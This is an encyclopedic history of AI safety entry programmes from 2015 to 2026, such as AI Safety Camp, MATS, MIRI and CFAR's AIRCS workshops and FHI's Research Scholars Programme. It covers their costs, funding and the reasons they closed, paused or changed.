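# AI safety entry programmes that closed, paused or changed identity, 2015 to 2026

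## What an entry programme is and how one can end

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm. An entry programme is a workshop, fellowship, bootcamp, course or advice service whose main aim is to help newcomers begin that work. Organisers have started many since 2015, but a good number have stopped, paused with no return date, or continued under another name or host.

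### Why newcomers needed special programmes

The field was small when the early programmes began. A career guide, 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, puts the number of people working full time on risks from advanced AI at a few dozen in 2017 and over a thousand in 2025. A few dozen people could not supervise many students, and few of them held university posts. A student in 2017 could learn machine learning in a computer science department and read in her own time about how a capable system might pursue the wrong goal, but hardly any degree taught the two together or ended in supervised research on the problem. Policy work had a similar gap. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of the field's hiring needs, cites some evidence of demand for people who combine technical and policy skills.

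In feedback forms from an early AI Safety Camp, a programme in which newcomers work in teams on a research project, one of the 21 respondents thought there were far fewer positions than people who wanted them. Others wanted the camp to favour applicants who had no connections in the field, and one had hoped for more help from senior researchers than the teams got. The shortage of positions was still a complaint after the field had grown. *There should be more AI safety orgs* argued for new organisations that could offer full-time employment, and also welcomed more training programmes.

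It is harder to say how much the programmes contributed to the growth. 80,000 Hours cites a survey of several hundred people in the field, in which over 60% named a specific field-building project as one of the most important factors in their choice of path. Such projects include podcasts and events as well as entry programmes, and the survey covered only people who had joined the field. It also does not show what they would have done without the project.

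### The main formats and what they cost

A residential workshop houses a group together for a few days to two weeks. At that early AI Safety Camp, participants formed small teams, prepared by video call, and then spent ten days together working on their projects while the organisers provided beds, meals and a timetable. Participants rated the ten days together, which needed a venue, at 4.48 out of 5 on average and the remote preparation at 3.33.

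A salaried fellowship employs the newcomer, usually for a year or more. The Research Scholars Programme at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research institute at the University of Oxford until 2024, offered two-year posts. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Research Scholars Programme* records two grants from May 2020, totalling £1,298,023 ($1,586,224), to hire future scholars. In 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended a further $3,121,861 over two years for the institute's research scholars programmes. Besides funding, a salaried fellowship needs an organisation to issue the employment contracts, which makes the format unusually dependent on its host.

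Bootcamps teach technical skills quickly and can be fairly cheap to run. ARENA, which trains people in the engineering side of safety research, pays for travel and four to five weeks of accommodation but gives no stipend. By its own count, 4 of 33 participants moved straight into AI safety roles and another 24 were actively looking for one. Bootcamps demand a lot of their teachers, who have to know the material well enough to do the research themselves.

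In a mentored research programme, each newcomer works on a project under an established researcher. The largest is MATS, based in Berkeley. In a funding request from about 2023–24, MATS reported 60 scholars, 15 mentors and eight full-time staff. It put the cost at roughly $35,000 per scholar, excluding staff time, which comes to about $2.1 million for one cohort. Each scholar also has at least an hour a week with a mentor, according to the MATS terms for summer 2025, and mentors' time is harder to secure than housing. Costs have since risen. Ryan Kidd, raising money for MATS for 2026, put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. For autumn 2026, MATS offered a stipend of $5,000 a month and $8,000 a month for computing, plus housing, meals and travel.

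AI Safety Camp had moved online by the end of 2023, when its organisers, Remmelt Ellen and Linda Linsefors, published two itemised budgets in *Funding case AI Safety Camp*. The smaller, $58,000, would pay two organisers $7,000 a month each for four months and cover $2,000 of software. They would start the teams without supporting them afterwards, and would have no time to evaluate the results or improve the next round. The larger, $313,000, included $126,000 to pay three organisers for six months and $185,000 in stipends for a projected 40 research leads and 120 team members. It works out to about $2,000 per participant, against $35,000 at MATS. This comparison makes the camp look less expensive partly because its participants could work from home around a job or a degree, whereas MATS housed its scholars in Berkeley.

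One-to-one advice doesn't need a venue or stipends, so nearly all of its cost is the adviser's time. An adviser at 80,000 Hours might talk to a journalist, a lawyer and a political staffer in one day. Adding a second adviser roughly doubles both the cost and the number of conversations, so growth does little to lower the cost per conversation.

Programmes of every format have trouble finding staff. 80,000 Hours reports that IAPS, a policy institute, received thousands of applications for one round of a three-month fellowship, but only a few qualified people applied for the job of helping to run it. A programme that loses its organiser may therefore struggle to find another, even if it has funding.

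### Who pays, and when

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was the largest funder of AI safety work over the period. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which is supported by donors, makes mostly small grants, many to individuals and young projects. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has supported several programmes. The FTX Future Fund gave on a large scale in 2022 until the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed that November. Private donors often give through Manifund, a website that lists projects seeking funding. Many programmes are not legal entities themselves, so they rely on a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and administers their funds.

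Funding for entry programmes tends to come in short instalments. In 2022 Open Philanthropy paid for MATS cohort by cohort. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS Program* records a grant for the third cohort and mentions an April grant for the previous one. Later, when MATS was well established, a grant from the same funder covered twelve months of running costs but did not fund another cohort. Longer commitments exist, but they can carry conditions. In 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended up to £13.4 million over three years for FHI as a whole and made part of the sum conditional on successful hiring, so failing to recruit would also reduce the institute's income.

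Restrictions on how funds can be used also cause problems. At the end of 2023, AI Safety Camp had $99,000 left from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but all of it was reserved for participants' stipends, and the camp had no money for salaries.

Organisers have to book rooms, sign up mentors and open applications months before a programme starts, often before they know whether they will get a grant. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, only a few dozen grantmakers work on AI safety worldwide, too few for what the field needs. If the decision arrives after the money has run out, the organisers can work unpaid, shrink the programme or announce nothing. A grant at that point can restore the budget, but it does not bring back staff who have taken other jobs. According to *Funding case AI Safety Camp*, the camp's organisers had frozen a year's worth of salary for three staff, their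 operations coordinator had left, and the two who remained ran the next edition as volunteers.

Programmes can often shrink, which is one reason a shortage of money doesn't always lead to closure. In *Funding Case*, Remmelt Ellen, Linda Linsefors and Robert Kralisch (2024) told donors what they could do at different funding levels for AI Safety Camp's eleventh edition. With $15,000 they would support ten projects without a full programme, with $40,000 they could run 25 projects, and only with $300,000 could they pay stipends. Crowdfunding can also set a minimum below which a campaign raises nothing. Ellen's *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp* asked for at least $20,000 by 6 March 2026, and under Manifund's rules donors get their pledges back if a project misses its minimum.

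Depending on one or two funders makes a programme more vulnerable, though it has advantages. In *Life, Death, and Zombies*, a study of small nonprofits in New York State, Searing (2020) sets out the standard theory that relying on a single type of revenue exposes an organisation to shocks. She also notes that many organisations grow faster by specialising in one source, because they learn what it requires. A programme that has learnt to satisfy Open Philanthropy may do very well for years, then have no alternative funder when it is refused.

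Even an orderly closure costs money. John MacIntosh, a consultant quoted in Nonprofit Quarterly's *Leading at the End*, advises organisations to keep three to six months of operating funds so that they can close well. Programmes funded by one cohort grant at a time will seldom have that much, and some probably stop before anyone formally decides to close them.

### Four kinds of ending

An entry programme can end in four ways:

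- **Closure.** The organisers, or the body they work for, end the programme and do not intend to resume it.
- **Indefinite pause.** The programme stops with no date for a return, and the organisers leave the possibility open.
- **Transfer to another host.** The activity moves to a different organisation, with or without the people who ran it.
- **Change of name or purpose.** The team or organisation carries on, but under a new label or with a new aim or audience.

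The categories overlap. Open Philanthropy closed its programme for funding university groups and handed most of the AI safety groups to Kairos, a field-building organisation. It said its view of the groups' value had not changed. This was a closure for the funder's staff, but a student who ran one of the groups would have seen it as a transfer.

Telling the endings apart from outside is harder still, because many programmes stop announcing dates without ever saying they have ended. An old web page that invites people to watch for the next round looks the same whether the organisers are resting, have quit, or are running something similar elsewhere. Scholars of nonprofits have the same problem even with official records. Searing used tax filings to classify four organisations as active and four as closed, then interviewed the people who had led them. Half of her initial classifications changed.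 Of the four she had classified as closed, one was operating normally, one had disbanded and re-formed as a related body, one existed on paper but no longer pursued its mission (her "zombie"), and one had actually closed. She concludes that the only reliable test is direct contact with the organisation or with others close to it.

Filings help even less with entry programmes, because only legal bodies file them, and a bootcamp inside a research organisation or a fellowship inside a university institute is not a legal body. Hernandez Ortiz (2022) combined official records with websites and other online traces in *Organizational Discontinuity in Nonprofit Organizations*, a dissertation that separates formal from informal closures and allows for temporary stops. For entry programmes, the equivalent online evidence is announcements, forum posts and archived pages, which can also mislead. In January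 2024 AI Safety Camp warned that its current edition might be its last and that there would be no tenth without funding. Some months later Ellen reported that there was enough money for back pay and for the organisers' salaries for the tenth edition.

### Trigger, reason and evidence

The trigger is the event that first interrupts a programme, such as a pandemic, a hiring freeze or running out of money. The reason for not restarting is whatever keeps the programme from resuming once the trigger has passed, and it is often different. For example, a pandemic may stop a residential workshop, but if the workshop has not resumed two years later, when travel is normal again, the pandemic no longer explains much. The organisers may have moved to other jobs or stopped believing that workshops are the best use of their time.

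Research on nonprofits supports separating what triggered a closure from why the programme did not restart. *How Nonprofits Close* (Duckles, Hager and Galaskiewicz, 2005) proposes a sequence of events to compare with accounts from former leaders of 31 closed organisations in Minneapolis–St. Paul. In this model, a failed programme, a loss of outside support or a financial crisis comes early, and any of these can bring on the others. The organisation reacts by expanding or cutting back. If that fails, its people lose commitment, quarrel or leave before it closes. When an organisation has completed its mission, its members drift away without a struggle to save it. The trigger therefore belongs near the start of the sequence, and the reason for not restarting belongs near the end, when the organisation is losing its staff.

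The model also implies that "we ran out of money" is an incomplete explanation. A funder may refuse because its own budget has shrunk or because it thinks little of the work, and the organisers' account is the same in both cases. At AI Safety Camp, the funder's limits and its opinion of the work both played a part. The evaluator who had assessed the camp for two funders was too busy to do so again, and he guessed that most of the new projects would not much interest him anyway. Popularity with participants gives a programme little protection in either case. Among Searing's eight nonprofits, the one with the most satisfied clients was the one that had closed for good.

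Claims about why a programme ended can be stated, corroborated or inferred. A stated cause is one the organiser gave. A corroborated cause is also supported by someone else in a position to know, such as a funder, a host or a former employee. A cause is inferred when the programme stopped soon after an event but nobody involved has said that the event was responsible. Stated causes deserve weight because organisers know things that outsiders do not, but organisers also have reputations and future grants to protect. Corroboration adds little if the second person is repeating what the organiser said. Inferred causes are the weakest, particularly for 2020 and late 2022, because the pandemic and the FTX collapse affected many programmes and almost any ending in those periods falls near one of them.

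The surviving evidence is also uneven. Data on nonprofits cover mostly active organisations and almost no defunct ones, as Innovators Magazine observes. Asking the people involved only partly corrects this, because a closed organisation's phone numbers and email addresses have usually stopped working, as Hernandez Ortiz points out, so the sample favours those researchers can still find. In AI safety, the best accounts come from organisers who chose to publish one, and they may well differ from the organisers who didn't. Some wrote to raise money, as AI Safety Camp did, so funding shortages are probably better documented than quarrels, exhaustion or a loss of faith in the work. When a larger organisation quietly dropped a programme, the organisers had no donors to appeal to and less reason to explain why it ended.

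## MIRI and CFAR: the summer fellowship and the AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that for most of its history worked on the theory of how to make a very capable AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), also in the San Francisco Bay Area, teaches reasoning techniques at residential workshops. From 2015 to early 2020 they ran two entry programmes together. The MIRI Summer Fellows Program was a yearly two- to three-week retreat, mainly for mathematicians. AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS) was a series of four- or five-day workshops that began in 2018.

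Neither programme appears to have run since early 2020, and MIRI never seems to have published a full account of why they ended. Most of the explanation comes from remarks the organisers made later while discussing other topics.

### The summer fellowship

In 2015 CFAR announced the first summer fellowship, a three-week programme planned for July if it could find at least 14 good participants. The organisers admitted that the idea was last-minute and that they had considered waiting a year. They went ahead because AI risk had recently become a more respectable subject, and mathematicians who would have been hard to interest before were now applying. Applicants needed no formal qualifications, though CFAR looked for mathematical knowledge and ability. Attendance was free, and people in exceptional need could get help with travel.

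The second programme, in June 2016, had 14 attendees, including undergraduates, startup founders and assistant professors. MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016) divides the programme's 16 days into four phases. Participants began with a four-day CFAR retreat on reasoning techniques. After a day off, they took a two-day course on MIRI's research agenda, then spent three days working on research topics together. After another day off, they spent three days on mixed activities, including forecasting practice, individual meetings with MIRI researchers, discussions of how to look for weaknesses in a system as an attacker would, and planning for later collaborations.

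MIRI gained one full-time and two part-time researchers from the 2015 group, which was a lot for an organisation of its size. MIRI's *September 2015 Newsletter* (2015) reported that Andrew Critch, a CFAR cofounder, had just become MIRI's fifth research fellow. Two more full-time researchers, Mihály Bárász and Scott Garrabrant, were due to join later that year, and MIRI credited both hires to a successful fundraiser and its summer workshop series. The 2016 recap lists only one full-time hire from the fellowship, so at most one of those two seems to have come from it. The fundraiser had brought in $629,123 from 258 donors, and without it MIRI might have found good candidates that it could not afford to employ.

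MIRI said the fellowship's main purpose was to teach problem-solving and give computer science researchers a crash course in MIRI's work, and described recruitment as a useful result. There is less evidence about how well the fellowship served its main purpose. MIRI does not seem to have published a comparable count of hires for the later groups, or an account of what the other participants went on to do.

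CFAR and MIRI planned the fifth programme, held from 9 to 24 August 2019, much further ahead than earlier ones. They closed applications on 31 March, interviewed finalists in the first half of April and sent decisions the same month. Food and lodging were free at CFAR's venue in Bodega Bay, on the coast north of San Francisco. Participants had to stay on site throughout, with no major appointments elsewhere and no big deadlines just afterwards. The organisers wanted them to understand how their own reasoning could go wrong, notice gaps in an argument, know what the field's leading researchers disagreed about, and make some progress on open questions. Participants spent several days on research with MIRI staff and had a writing day towards the end. MIRI (2019) listed the results of that day among its public writing for the year.

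The fellowship also favoured MIRI's own research questions. The organisers wanted people interested in "embedded agency", MIRI's term for the problem of how a system can reason about a world it is part of. Few other organisations worked on this, so a participant who became interested in it would have been a natural recruit for MIRI but would have had few other places to apply.

### The AIRCS workshops

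In 2017 MIRI began a new line of research, and at the end of that year it announced that it hoped to hire about ten research staff within two years. It needed programmers as well as mathematicians. A significant part of the work was in Haskell, a language in which programmers build software out of mathematical functions, and MIRI wanted people who enjoyed finding the right abstraction for a problem. CFAR staff started the AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS) workshops in February 2018 as a fairly independent project, but they grew into one of CFAR's main activities.

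CFAR had already run a similar workshop, "CFAR for ML", in September 2016, with a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. Participants did most of an ordinary CFAR workshop, then spent an extra day discussing AI alignment. One of the organisers described it in a comment on *AIRCS Workshop*, a participant's account on the discussion site LessWrong. MIRI did not help run the 2016 workshop, which had 23 participants, compared with about 15 at a typical AIRCS workshop. The same organiser wrote that AIRCS had changed quickly and that its later editions spent more time on AI risk, including the mistakes in reasoning that tend to come up when people discuss it.

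AIRCS took place in a former bed-and-breakfast in Bodega Bay, where most participants shared rooms. MIRI's web page for the series, *AI Risk for Computer Scientists*, listed the programme, lodging, meals and travel from anywhere in the world as free. Days were made up of talks, classes, discussions and walks, with frequent breaks, and evenings often included games or a night hike. Part of the teaching resembled CFAR's usual material on reasoning, and the rest covered forecasting, competing views of where the technical problems lay, and possible research directions. MIRI and CFAR supplied most of the staff and drew participants largely from groups whose style of thinking they liked, such as functional programmers.

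The sources give the length as four days, four and a half days or five days. These probably describe the same timetable, since the author of *AIRCS Workshop* counted four days and five nights. The figures for how often the workshops ran are harder to reconcile:

| Source | Frequency of AIRCS |
|---|---|
| CFAR and MIRI, in the 2019 call for fellowship applications | About once every two months |
| An organiser's comment on *AIRCS Workshop* | About nine a year since February 2018 |
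| MIRI, in December 2019 | Eight in 2019, with ten planned for 2020 |

The count of eight is the most reliable, because it covers a single year that was almost over. It fits an average of about nine a year if 2018 was slightly busier or the organiser was rounding. "Once every two months" would mean only six a year and looks like a loose description. By the higher figures, MIRI and CFAR had run about 17 workshops by the end of 2019. At 15 people each, that is roughly 250 places, although some people attended more than once.

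MIRI used the workshops heavily for hiring. In its December 2019 fundraising post, MIRI said that its hires and job trials typically came from AIRCS, and that it knew no better way to help talented people become productive AI researchers and engineers. Its research team had grown by eight people in two years, and a ninth was due to start in February 2020, which would bring the team to 20. Even if all nine had come through AIRCS, that would be about one MIRI researcher for every two workshops. This estimate is rough because the team's net growth leaves out anyone who joined and then left. MIRI also credited its programmes with "a good number" of hires at other AI safety organisations, but did not say how many. It was asking donors for $1 million at the time, so it had good reason to present the workshops favourably.

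MIRI could also use the workshops to reach people who would not have read its research. Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell programmer who had joined MIRI, wrote in a comment on *AIRCS Workshop* that he had attended about eight to ten of them. He was known among functional programmers and did not want to give them the wrong impression of MIRI, so he used the workshops to learn which ways of talking about AI safety worked with them.

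### A rejected applicant's account

The most detailed description of an AIRCS workshop is *AIRCS Workshop: How I failed to be recruited at MIRI*, a post by a rejected applicant writing as ArthurRainbow. He was a former postdoctoral researcher in logic and automata theory, living in France and looking for work. In February 2019 he saw a post in which Buck Shlegeris, who recruited for MIRI, urged software engineers in the effective altruism movement to apply. Arthur took an online quiz, had two one-hour calls with a MIRI researcher and did a two-day programming task, for which MIRI paid him well. MIRI wanted to meet him at a workshop before deciding.

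He enjoyed much of the workshop. The other participants were interesting, the small groups allowed real discussion, and the staff took care not to distress anyone with talk of catastrophe. But he had gone there to find out what a person could do to advance AI safety research, and in *AIRCS Workshop* he called his attempt a complete failure. When he asked a staff member, he was told to read the problems on an online forum and write down any ideas he had. He still did not know what he would do at MIRI if it hired him, partly because MIRI kept most of its research private by default and had little to show an outsider.

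Arthur had more success finding out why the staff thought AI so dangerous, though they did not convince him. He asked several of them why they put the chance of catastrophe this century at 2 percent or more. One replied that AI was fewer than ten breakthroughs away from matching human abilities in general. In a talk, Shlegeris compared the computing power of brains with that of computers and asked the group what was wrong with the argument. Arthur, who had taught programming, thought the comparison showed very little, because programs do not work by default and someone has to know how to write them. After several conversations, he concluded that he was simply more pessimistic than the staff about how far future research would get. A MIRI staff member told him that his questions showed he had not understood the risks.

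Arthur's main complaint was that a course in examining one's own thinking was also a job interview. Participants practised CFAR's techniques on personal problems, and his biggest problem was that he had no salary. The instructor helping him with it might later give an opinion on whether to hire him. Several sessions used "circling", a group exercise in which people try to describe what they are feeling at that moment. There were two small circles in the first two days and a long one for everyone on the third. Another participant asked why they were doing this when they had only four days and were supposed to be discussing AI. Arthur found it very awkward to discuss his feelings in front of a possible employer. He also had to fill in a feedback form before he knew the result. About half a week after the workshop, Shlegeris told him that MIRI did not want to go further with him for now.

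Shlegeris replied to the post at length. He thought that Arthur had misinterpreted several things people said, and that "being asked to be as honest as possible" described circling poorly. But he confirmed that the workshop was the deciding factor in MIRI's decision. He had guessed beforehand that Arthur knew too little about AI safety to be a good fit immediately, but invited him because Arthur was a very good programmer and the gamble seemed worth taking. He agreed that the situation was awkward, and said that he wished he knew how to handle it better and believed he did warn applicants about it.

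Anna Salamon, a CFAR cofounder who taught at the workshops, replied that AIRCS was only partly a recruiting programme for MIRI. She also considered it a good outcome if people came back to several workshops while they learnt about the field, took AI safety jobs elsewhere or discovered that the work did not suit them, as well as if they joined MIRI directly. She added that the organisers kept adjusting the format in response to feedback, but that this was slow.

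Arthur's account is one person's memory of an intense few days, and he made mistakes. After another participant corrected his report of a talk about simulating a worm's nervous system, Arthur wrote that he was becoming alarmed by how much he had got wrong. A commenter on *AIRCS Workshop* thought that participants generally had a very good time, and that the mixture of socialising and hiring had affected Arthur more than most. But Arthur pointed out that all the early comments came from staff of MIRI, CFAR or LessWrong. He and the recruiter agree on the most important point, which is that AIRCS was a stage in MIRI's hiring process for some participants, so the workshops would lose much of their purpose if MIRI stopped hiring.

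### How the programmes stopped

At the end of 2019, MIRI expected to add around ten more research staff by the end of 2021, run ten AIRCS workshops in 2020 and possibly try a shorter version of the summer fellowship. The last AIRCS workshops took place in late 2019 and early 2020, before the pandemic. There is no sign that a sixth summer fellowship took place.

The pandemic is the obvious reason both programmes stopped. Each brought participants together in one house, and AIRCS flew them in from all over the world. In March 2020 MIRI moved most of its operations to more rural areas, where many of its researchers lived and worked together in quarantine groups for the year. Losing the Berkeley office mattered less, because AIRCS participants had used it only as a meeting point for the two-hour drive to Bodega Bay.

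MIRI's hiring stopped around the same time. In *I applied for a MIRI job in 2020. Here's what happened next*, published in June 2022, an applicant describes applying for a software engineering post in late February 2020. MIRI promised to get in touch once the pandemic no longer prevented it from hiring, but never did. This is a single case, and an administrative mistake could explain it, but it fits the wider pattern of MIRI first treating the pandemic as a delay and then not returning to its earlier plans.

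By December 2020 MIRI had lost confidence in the research for which it had been recruiting. A year earlier, it had wanted more programmers to speed up this work. Nate Soares, its executive director, wrote in the year-end update from MIRI (2020) that the project, begun in 2017, had "largely failed". It had aimed to find a new basis for building AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, which trains neural networks through many small corrections. Neither Soares nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's cofounder, still had enough hope for the project to make it their main work. Soares did not know whether it had failed because of poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory itself. Some staff were leaving, some were trying to rescue the research and others were looking for something new.

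MIRI could probably have paid for more AIRCS workshops if it had wanted them. In 2020 it received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from other donors. This was roughly $1 million less than it spent, but MIRI considered its support strong enough to skip a winter fundraiser, and preferred to wait until it had firmer plans to show donors. It expected to spend between $6 million and $7.5 million in 2021. AIRCS was unlikely to be more than a small part of that, since salaries made up the vast majority of MIRI's costs.

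In October 2021, CFAR's Salamon said that MIRI had sponsored AIRCS to recruit for particular research programmes, paying the direct expenses and lending researchers to help run it. MIRI had since discontinued those programmes, and she said that this, more than the pandemic, was why AIRCS had not resumed once vaccines were available. She was still interested in running similar workshops if another group would pay the expenses or provide researchers, though they would have less to do with MIRI.

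The person who stated this cause was in a good position to know, and MIRI's report ten months earlier that the research had failed gives it some support. But MIRI made the decision to stop sponsoring the workshops, and it does not appear to have published an explanation. Neither organisation seems to have given a reason for ending the summer fellowship. The same change in research could explain both endings, since both programmes brought people into MIRI's research team. The case is weaker for the fellowship, because MIRI was still publishing work on embedded agency in 2020 and still described it as some of its most interesting work.

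MIRI's change of strategy also cost CFAR funding. In a fundraising post for CFAR at the end of 2025, Salamon wrote that a large majority of its donations from 2012 to 2020 had come from people worried about AI risk, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they thought it would help with AI risk in some other way. Once MIRI no longer wanted recruits, CFAR would have needed a new sponsor for AIRCS and a new argument for many of its donors.

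There is also some evidence that staff were exhausted, though it concerns CFAR as a whole. Salamon recalled that many instructors had "very hard times" between 2013 and 2020, and compared their troubles with those of touring bands. She had been constantly frightened about AI risk. At workshops she had paid most attention to guests who might do good safety research, donate or spread CFAR's ideas, and had been too tired to take much interest in what else people could do. She later thought that she and some of her colleagues had tried to influence participants without listening to them enough in return. She hesitated to run the workshops again mainly because she was unsure whether CFAR could change this.

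A former CFAR employee, who left in 2019 after three years, was much harsher. Responding to CFAR's announcement of new workshops, he wrote that some staff had not reliably put participants' interests first and had pursued agendas they often did not disclose. He thought this had not been a problem for more than 95 percent of participants. He chose not to describe particular incidents, which makes the criticism hard to assess, and he did not connect it with the end of AIRCS.

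Salamon's doubts probably contributed to CFAR's long break from its ordinary workshops. In the 2025 announcement she dated them to a personal crisis in 2020, when she came to think that too much of her work at CFAR, and of her recruiting for MIRI, had been getting people to adopt a shared outlook. Her doubts explain the end of AIRCS less convincingly, because in 2021, after that crisis, she was still willing to run similar workshops with outside support. She also wrote her fuller account five years after the last workshop, and people's reasons can become clearer or change in that time.

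MIRI eventually wrote on the AIRCS web page that, as of 2023, it was not actively planning any workshops but might run more in the future. AIRCS is therefore paused indefinitely, although the pause had already lasted about three years by then.

In 2024 MIRI announced that it had changed strategy again the previous year. It now thought it very unlikely that alignment research would succeed in time to prevent human extinction. Political and public interest in AI since the release of ChatGPT gave it a little more hope, so it would seek an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans, and would put more effort into explaining its views to a wide audience. It would continue research, but probably as a lower priority. The change came long after AIRCS had ended, but it made a revival less likely, because MIRI now needed policy researchers and writers more than the programmers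 AIRCS had been so good at attracting.

### New workshops and a governance fellowship

CFAR was the first to resume its activities, though it did not return to AI safety recruitment. It had run some experimental workshops in Prague in 2022, and *June 2025 Experimental Mini-Workshop* (Kingsley, 2025) describes a short session at a summer camp that encouraged the staff to do more. In 2025, after "about five years of hibernation", CFAR announced two pilot workshops, one in California that November and one near Austin, Texas, in January 2026. Both took place, and CFAR scheduled another in the San Francisco Bay Area for 30 September to 4 October 2026.

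These are general courses in reasoning, and about two-thirds of the material comes from CFAR's earlier workshops. They last four and a half days, much like AIRCS, but participants pay between $2,000 and $5,000 depending on their income, whereas AIRCS was free. All the instructors now work very part-time. Salamon thinks this is healthier for them and makes it easier to consider closing CFAR, since its staff no longer depend on it for their whole income. CFAR's finances are still uncertain. It received $150,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $166,000 from a private donor during 2025, but its later fundraiser fell short of its goal. CFAR has no sponsor in need of recruits, so it has to persuade participants and donors that the workshops themselves are worth paying for.

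MIRI returned to entry programmes with a fellowship suited to its new strategy. In *Announcing*, Brewer and Barnett (2025) invited applications for an eight-week programme with MIRI's Technical Governance Team, which works on how countries could limit AI development and check that others were doing the same. Fellows would receive $1,200 a week for 40 hours of work. They would choose a project during an opening week in Berkeley, then spend seven weeks carrying it out from home with guidance from the team. Suggested projects included detecting secret AI training on monitored chips, working out how inspectors could monitor chip production during a halt in AI development, and analysing the US president's legal powers to intervene.

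One of the main aims of the new fellowship, as of AIRCS, was to find full-time staff. MIRI would be able to judge candidates on seven weeks of research, whereas at AIRCS it had relied on a few days of conversation and, at least in Arthur's case, a programming test. Brewer and Barnett also wanted fellows who already had experience in research or policy and could work alone for long stretches, while some people had arrived at AIRCS knowing almost nothing about AI safety. They could not sponsor visas, although anyone who needed one could presumably have done most of the work from abroad.

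The fellowship ran in the summer of 2026. MIRI then published the reading lists and research advice it had prepared for the fellows in *Recommendations for people getting into technical AI*, partly because it had no plans to run another fellowship in the near future. The original announcement, however, had invited people to register their interest in later cohorts. In MIRI's experience, promising researchers had already spent a good deal of time studying the subject before they joined a programme. The guide was meant to help newcomers with the first couple of dozen hours of that preparation, but MIRI had written most of it for a single group and warned that it might not keep it up to date.

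## The Future of Humanity Institute: the Research Scholars Programme and the Oxford hiring freeze

MIRI stopped recruiting after it lost faith in the research that recruits would have joined. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), by contrast, still wanted newcomers and had millions of pounds to pay them when its host stopped it from hiring. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded FHI in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's future, including the risk of extinction. It belonged to Oxford University's Faculty of Philosophy. Philanthropists came to provide much of its money, but the university employed its researchers.

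### A two-year post with few fixed duties

By 2018 FHI had plenty of applicants for its research jobs but thought many of them unsuitable. Anders Sandberg, who worked at FHI from 2006 until it closed, recalled in the institute's fullest account of itself, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), that candidates were often too narrowly focused and too little interested in connecting their research with other people's. To find and train broader researchers, FHI launched the Research Scholars Programme in 2018 under the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt. Scholars spent two years at the institute, learning from its researchers and joining their discussions.

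The posts at the Future of Humanity Institute were ordinary university jobs. According to one job description, a *Senior Research Scholar* had a 24-month fixed-term contract in the Faculty of Philosophy and earned £32,236 to £36,609 a year. A more junior grade was open to people who had just finished a first degree or were about to.

Scholars decided how to divide their time between research, study and practical work. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Research Scholars Programme* web page, they could join up to four project cycles a year, each consisting of six weeks of supervised research. In the second year they spent three to six months on a larger project. An adviser met them every fortnight, and each scholar chose a board to review their progress every quarter. FHI discouraged people who wanted close management. It also suggested that anyone who already knew what they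 wanted to work on might do better to start a PhD.

The selection process favoured breadth too. Applicants listed questions that made them curious and projects they thought valuable, then described two of the projects in detail. Longlisted applicants did a trial task, and the final candidates had an interview. Rose Hadshar, the programme's project manager, recalled in replies to readers of her post *What FHI's Research Scholars Programme is like* (Hadshar, 2020) that just under half of the successful applicants had previously been unknown to everyone on the selection committee. This was unusually open for a field in which newcomers often complained of lacking connections.

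AI safety was only one of the programme's subjects. Scholars co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper on how a trained system might acquire goals different from those its designers intended. The journalist Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that two scholars worked with the FHI researcher Owain Evans on a test of whether language models give truthful answers. Others studied engineered pathogens or moral uncertainty, some advised governments, and several contributed to a study in *Science* of how well restrictions in 41 countries had slowed COVID-19. Scholars also helped to run other entry programmes, including the Human-aligned AI Summer School in 2019. The programme therefore contributed less to AI safety than one might expect from its total number of scholars, though some of that contribution reached people who never held a post at FHI.

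Hadshar's post collects comments from about 11 of the first 19 scholars. She chose and lightly edited them, and warned that they were probably not representative. Many liked the freedom, and one called joining the best career decision they could have made at the time. Several also found the freedom difficult. One scholar with a background in mathematics was used to knowing whether a proof worked, but at FHI could use any method from any discipline and had little way to tell whether a paper was good or progress was too slow. One of the few philosophers sometimes felt isolated and wanted more senior people who knew the subject. Another scholar had given fewer talks and attended fewer conferences than in a previous job, because little in the programme encouraged contact with outsiders. These problems were hard to avoid in a programme that recruited generalists and let them choose their own work.

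### How many scholars there were and where they went

FHI's announcements do not number the cohorts consistently. Hadshar's figures allow a reconstruction:

| Cohort | Applicants | Scholars |
|---|---|---|
| First, from October 2018 | About 150 | 9 |
| Second, 2019 | About 250 | 10 |
| Third, due to start in spring 2021 | Not published | 8 planned |

In August 2020 Hadshar invited applications for a third cohort. The Future of Humanity Institute called the same cohort the second in its advertisement for about eight posts from spring 2021. "Third" is almost certainly right, because the first two cohorts add up to the 19 scholars Hadshar mentions, and the institute had already advertised six to ten posts for a 2019 cohort.

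Ten scholars left in autumn 2020, one more than were in the first cohort. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) let people leave early for another opportunity, so the tenth may have come from the 2019 group. FHI's *Next steps for departing research scholars* gives plans for eight of the ten. Three stayed at FHI: Chris van Merwijk joined its AI safety team, Cassidy Nelson continued as acting co-lead of its biotechnology team, and Max Daniel became the programme's project manager. Carina Prunkl took a postdoctoral post at Oxford's new Institute for Ethics in AI. Ondrej Bajgar had an offer for a doctorate in autonomous machines, also at Oxford. Ashwin Acharya went to a research centre on emerging technology, and Ozzie Gooen received $200,000 to run the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute. Xavier Tierney began a master's degree in economics.

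This was a good result for FHI, since the programme had supplied three of its staff. It is weaker evidence of what the programme did for the scholars, because some had worked in research before they arrived and nobody has published a comparison with the applicants who narrowly missed a place. Hadshar herself thought the programme's value was still quite uncertain when the first cohort was about to finish.

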